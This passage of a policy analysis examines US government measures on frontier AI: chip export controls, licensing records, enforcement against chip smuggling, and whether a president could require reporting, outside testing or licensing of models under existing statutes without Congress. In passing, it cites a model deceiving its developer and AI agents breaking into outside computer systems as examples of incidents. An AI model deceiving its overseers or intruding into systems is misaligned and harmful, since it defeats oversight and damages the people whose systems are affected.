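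The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry into AI companies. The commission can demand documents and testimony, so companies can spend time and money responding even if it finds nothing illegal. The inquiry would change how companies develop models only if it led to a court order or settlement, or if companies changed their practices to avoid one.

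### Chip controls in practice

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It set limits on how fast a chip could be and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 Commerce tightened the limits to cover them. Nvidia responded with another weakened chip, the H20.

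In April 2025 the Trump administration also required a license for the H20. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The administration allowed sales again that summer. Without the controls, Nvidia probably would not have designed these slower chips or taken that loss.

The controls' effect on China's computing power is much harder to determine. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Those limits may have been too loose to stop a Chinese company from building a strong model, as critics can argue, but they may also have forced DeepSeek to find more efficient methods because it could not buy better chips, as supporters can answer.

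A good estimate would require three numbers that are hard to get: how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, how many they obtained by smuggling or by renting computers abroad, and how many good chips Huawei and other Chinese suppliers can make. The controls may have increased Chinese suppliers' output by protecting Huawei's home market.

Chip smuggling is hard to measure because undetected shipments go unrecorded. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips that a network had illegally exported or tried to export. Cases like this show that smuggling happens on a commercial scale, but they establish only a minimum amount. An increase in prosecutions could reflect more smuggling or more enforcement.

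### Rules that nobody had to follow

The AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's last major chip rule, would have extended licensing to much of the world and put export controls on the weights of advanced models. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, issued the rule in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Just before that date, the new administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

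BIS instead issued guidance warning companies about using certain Huawei chips, letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and selling to buyers who might pass chips on to China. Such guidance can prompt a careful company to check its customers, but a company that wants the sale can still take the risk unless the transaction breaks an existing rule.

The administration also drafted a replacement for Biden's rule, but Freifeld (2026) reported in March that it had withdrawn the draft. Commerce had promised not to repeat Biden's "burdensome" approach, yet people who had seen the draft thought it was quite burdensome too. A former official said the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security.

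Officials never enforced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide limits, so it was never a working restriction on chips. It may still have had some effect, because lawyers and companies presumably spent months preparing for it.

### Licenses, rented chips and Megaspeed

The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, five months after the administration agreed to allow H200 sales to China, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent and Alibaba together accounted for 225,000 of the chips. Both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

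None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. A license only permits a sale. The buyer can still change its mind, either government can obstruct the sale, and the seller can decide it is no longer worthwhile. An estimate that added all 880,000 chips to China's computing power would therefore have been badly wrong in May.

The controls also left a gap, because a Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in another country's data center and use them over the internet without importing them. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule to address this. The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect, and its success will depend on whether data center operators can find out who their customers really are.

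Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether it had helped smuggle restricted chips to China. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

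On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what exporters can sell them without a license. It did so about a year after the handover and less than a month after the Times reported on a former Megaspeed executive's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the decision, though Commerce might eventually have acted without the scandal. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

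Enforcement against Megaspeed could reduce smuggling, or its customers could move to another company. Tracking suspicious orders across the region, not only Megaspeed's own purchases, would show which happened. Congress may also use the defense bill to take some of these choices away from Commerce.

### Which actions had the most effect?

The table ranks the actions by how strong the evidence is that they changed something outside the government's own paperwork.

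| Action | Whom it bound | Did the effect last? | Would it have happened anyway? | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip export controls, from 2022 | Chip sellers | Yes, despite several reversals | No | How much computing power China would otherwise have |
| 2. Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | The ban did not, but Anthropic's promises remain | Probably not | The government's full evidence of danger |
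| 3. Defense Production Act survey, 2024 | Developers of the most powerful models | No, regular reports were only a proposal when Trump revoked the order | Only in part | What companies reported and how officials used it |
| 4. Federal testing body, from 2023 | No company | Yes, under three names | Only in part | Whether its tests changed any releases |
| 5. White House pledges, 2023 | Nobody | On paper | Probably much of it | What companies did before they signed |
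| 6. Voluntary review order, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Too early to tell | Only in part | Which developers take part because of it |
| 7. Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal agencies | Too early to tell | Not applicable until there is a clear effect | Which bills states dropped or weakened |
| 8. White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody | Too early to tell | Only in part | What the auditors examine and find |

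The chip controls rank first, ahead of the Fable 5 order, because they have affected sales for four years. The two could reasonably be swapped. The evidence that the government caused a specific change is stronger for Fable 5, since the models went offline the day the order arrived. The Fable 5 order also matters more to someone interested only in how developers make their models safer, because the chip controls don't cover testing or safeguards.

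The Pentagon's label is hard to rank without evidence on whether many customers dropped Anthropic. If many did, it would probably rank near the top. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is also hard to rank until it produces a case or a settlement.

The accord could move up quickly if, for example, a company that had no outside auditor in September hires one by the end of December and then fixes a weakness the auditor finds. That would be better evidence of an effect than anything researchers have found for the 2023 pledges. If the companies only announce auditors they were already using, the accord should stay near the bottom.

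## Could a president impose mandatory AI safety rules without Congress?

A president could probably make frontier developers report their largest training runs and require outside testing of the models the government buys. No existing statute clearly lets a president require every developer to get a license before deploying a model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing models "would almost certainly require new legislation", but that existing powers might achieve parts of it.

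Trump has opposed mandatory AI safety rules, so the question matters mainly for a later president, or for Trump if an accident changes his mind. Suppose that president wants to impose three duties on AI developers. They would have to report every training run above 10²⁶ computing operations, and every serious incident within 72 hours. They would also have to let outside experts test each new model before release, and get a federal license to deploy it.

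### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Its section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can demand reports from any person and inspect records and premises. The information must help the president administer the Act, and administering it includes studying whether American industry can support national defense.

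Biden used this power for his 2024 survey of developers. Reports on training runs are easy to justify under it, because officials can't judge the country's AI capacity without knowing who is training the largest models. Incident reports are harder to justify. The theft of a model's weights is obviously connected to defense, but a model that deceives its developer may have little to do with industrial capacity.

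The penalty for defying such a demand is also small. The maximum is a $10,000 fine, a year in jail or both, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes federal statutes. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $10,000 about every 30 seconds, so the threat of jail would matter much more than the fine.

Another part of the Act lets the president make companies accept and perform contracts "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of their other work (U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*). A steel mill, for example, might have to fill an order for tank armor before one for car bodies. The Pentagon could try to use this power to buy its evaluators early access to a new model. But the contract would not stop the developer from releasing the model to everyone else on the same day.

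The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which is the closest the Act comes to a licensing power. But he can control how a material reaches civilian buyers only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defense. Advanced chips might qualify, but a finished model can run in many places at once, so a president would have a better case for rationing chips than for licensing models.

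In February 2026, the Pentagon considered using the Act to loosen restrictions on an AI model rather than impose them. During a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, officials warned that they might invoke the Act to use the company's products without its approval. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts called this unprecedented. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded that the threat probably relied on the power to compel contracts, which goes much further than Biden's request for information. Biden's survey makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it doesn't make every demand lawful.

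Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. A stopgap law that Trump signed in September moved the date from 30 September; the text is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The power to demand information would last another two years.

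### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to control "the export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" under American jurisdiction. Congress wrote it to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. "In-country transfer" means a transfer within a foreign country, so the Act does not cover an ordinary sale from one American to another. But "export" includes releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States, as in the order on Claude Fable 5.

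A president could require a license before foreigners use a model and make outside testing a condition of the license. A developer might then have to withhold the model from everyone, as happened with Fable 5. A developer that could verify that all its users were American would not need the license.

Developers could also argue that answering a foreign customer's question is not an export, because the model's weights never leave the developer's computers. For years the Commerce Department itself treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. Anthropic complied with the June order, so the episode did not settle the point.

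Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to narrow the economic powers that presidents had claimed under a First World War statute. Presidents have mostly used IEEPA for sanctions. To invoke it, a president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. The president can then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest".

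IEEPA could support a duty on cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models on American computers. It is a poor basis for regulating an American company that trains a model for American customers. Foreigners own shares in many developers, so a president might claim that these shareholders have an interest in the models, but the same argument would put most large American companies under emergency control. Another Lawfare article concluded that IEEPA could be dismissed fairly easily as a basis for requiring vetting of models before release.

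### Contracts and consumer protection

The main federal purchasing law, from 1949, lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" system of buying goods and services. In 1979 a federal appeals court allowed Jimmy Carter to require large contractors to follow his limits on wages and prices. Joe Biden later required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Several appeals courts ruled against him, partly because they found the policy had too little to do with efficient purchasing, though one ruled for him before the dispute became moot.

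An agency that buys a model can easily justify outside testing, since a faulty model could leak government data or fail in use. Requiring tests of models the developer sells only to private customers would be harder. A president can also stop agencies from buying from a company. In February 2026, Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, as Business Today (2026) reported. A later president could do the same to developers that refuse safety tests, but this would have little effect on a company with enough other customers.

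The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress created the commission in 1914 to police unfair competition and added this consumer protection power in 1938. A developer that advertises outside testing and then skips it may be deceiving its customers. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh the harm.

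The FTC has used that test against companies with poor data security. In 2015 an appeals court let it pursue a hotel chain that hackers had breached several times. In 2018 another court threw out an order against a medical laboratory because the order demanded reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. If a model harmed consumers, the commission might be able to make its developer accept specific tests or regular audits. It would have more trouble requiring every developer to run tests before any harm occurred. It has a better basis for the reporting duty, because a separate power lets it demand annual or special reports from companies.

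Presidents gained firmer control of the FTC on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop a president from firing FTC commissioners over policy disagreements (Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*). The National Constitution Center notes that a companion decision on the Federal Reserve reached the opposite result. The law firm Weil points out that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC, so the practical change depends on how future presidents use the power. Even a president who chooses who runs the commission cannot give it powers that Congress has not granted.

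### How courts would judge a new claim of power

In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action conflicts with what Congress wants.

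Congress has authorized the president to demand training data under the Defense Production Act. A president who required a license without authorization from Congress would have to rely on constitutional powers alone, and these include no general power to regulate domestic business. Bills die for many reasons, so Congress's failure to pass the FRONTIER Act does not put it in conflict with a president who wants safety rules. But if the July version became law, a president who restricted a model over an imminent catastrophic risk by any means other than the bill's stop orders would be defying Congress.

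Courts are also skeptical when officials find a sweeping new power in an old statute. The major questions doctrine requires "clear congressional authorization" for an action of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the Court has not settled how important an action must be. The Court also has not decided whether a statute must grant the power explicitly or whether the doctrine is only one aid to interpretation.

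Requiring a license for every frontier model would almost certainly raise a major question. The government would decide when some of the world's largest companies could sell their main products, and Congress is debating that issue now. Answering a survey would cost companies far less, and the Defense Production Act already explicitly authorizes the president to demand information, so the major questions doctrine is less of a threat to a reporting requirement.

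The latest test came in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA did not authorize Trump's tariffs. The government had relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts, joined on this point only by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine and wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to it. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

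All six justices agreed that a general power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. IEEPA expressly mentions licenses, so quite the same objection would not apply to an AI license. A general license would more likely fail because the law covers only property with a foreign interest.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes creative readings of statutes riskier. Before that decision, judges often accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. If Commerce argued that every answer an AI model gives a foreign user is an export, a judge could disagree. The president would have more room to decide which reports he needs under the Defense Production Act, because Congress left that to "his discretion".

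### How far could a president push these powers?

A president's lawyers would argue that Congress used broad language because it could not predict future threats. AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026. Judges know less about such dangers than officials with classified information, so courts often defer to presidents on national security. In 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

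The government made a similar case for its tariffs. According to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*, it argued that the dispute was really about foreign affairs and emergencies, and cited Richard Nixon's temporary tariffs in the early 1970s. The government lost, but a future president could argue that the ruling matters less for safety tests, because the Constitution gives the power to tax specifically to Congress and Roberts thought his concerns applied with particular force to that power.

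A legally doubtful order can also have effects before a court stops it. Lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and importers kept paying. Some of the tariffs lasted about a year, and an AI order that lasted that long could affect several generations of models. Companies may also choose not to sue a government that licenses their exports and buys their products. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual form of court review, although companies can still claim that officials exceeded their powers.

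Even if the leading developers accepted an AI order, a start-up or a customer that lost access to a model might challenge it in court. Seven small businesses and 12 states brought the two tariff cases, while larger companies could wait for the result.

Opponents would answer that Congress wrote these laws for other problems. Lawfare's analysis, republished in part by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted that Congress designed the Defense Production Act's powers of compulsion for "steel mills and tank factories". The original Act also let presidents requisition property and control wages and prices. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. When Congress wants companies to get approval before selling a dangerous product, it usually says so explicitly, as it did for new drugs.

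Presidents have nevertheless stretched the idea of national defense. In October 2026 Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defense, which could allow federal funding for private projects (Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for using the Act to subsidize favored industries. These examples do little to support a licensing rule, because a developer that cannot release its product has a reason to sue, unlike an oil company receiving money it wants.

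The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic is also a reason for supporters of safety rules to be cautious. If the Act lets one president compel developers to add safeguards, the next might use it to make them remove some. The case for broad power is strong enough to support reports and some testing, but not a general license.

### The three duties under five laws

The ratings below are estimates of whether a court would uphold each duty. No court has ruled on most of them.

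| Law | Report training runs and incidents | Outside testing before release | License to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Likely for training runs, contestable for incidents | Contestable for government access to a model, unlikely for delaying its release | Unlikely |
| Export Control Reform Act | Contestable, as a condition of an export license | Contestable, as a condition of an export license | Contestable for foreign users, unlikely for Americans |
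| IEEPA | Contestable for foreign customers, otherwise unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Federal purchasing law | Likely for contractors | Likely for models the government buys, contestable for a contractor's other models | Unlikely |
| FTC's powers | Likely for periodic reports, contestable for a 72-hour deadline | Contestable against one company after harm, unlikely as a general rule | Unlikely |

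A president could use the Defense Production Act to collect information about model training, require testing in federal contracts, and require export licenses for the riskiest models. Together, these measures would cover many large developers, but the duties would differ from one company to another. A developer that sold only to private American customers might only have to file reports.

### What a short statute would need

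To impose all three duties on every frontier developer, Congress would need to add at least five things to current law:

- A definition of the models and developers it covers, with express permission for an agency to update the computing threshold by rule.
- A duty to report training runs and serious incidents by fixed deadlines, whether or not they involve defense or foreign customers.
- A right for approved outsiders to test a model before release, and a ban on releasing it until they finish.
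- A license requirement, with a safety standard, a deadline for the government's decision and quick access to a court.
- Penalties large enough to matter to the biggest developers.

Congress could answer most of the major questions objection with one sentence saying that the Commerce Department "may prohibit the deployment of a covered model without a license." Expressly allowing the department to set technical thresholds would also protect its choices after *Loper Bright*.

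The definition should be narrower than current law's definition of "artificial intelligence," which covers far more than frontier models. In his order on the term "super intelligence," Trump told his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition by late November 2026, but as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, only Congress can adopt it.

Licensing would probably be the hardest of the three duties to pass. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on outside assessments and stop orders. Under this approach, most developers would not have to wait for permission, but it works only if officials spot the danger in time.

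After *Slaughter*, Congress may no longer be able to protect a new AI regulator by limiting the president's power to fire its leaders. A statute could instead require inspections by set dates and let state attorneys general sue developers that break the rules. Enforcement would then depend less on whether the president supported the law.

Congress could put at least the reporting duty into law when it renews the Defense Production Act, which it has done at least 53 times. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to extend the Act to 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also limit priority contracts to declared national, natural-disaster or public health emergencies, which would narrow what a president can do alone. Sponsors of AI rules could try to add incident reports and higher fines to the bill.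 Congress could briefly extend expiring programs in December, perhaps into January or March 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If the Act gets only another short extension then, the new Congress will handle the next renewal.
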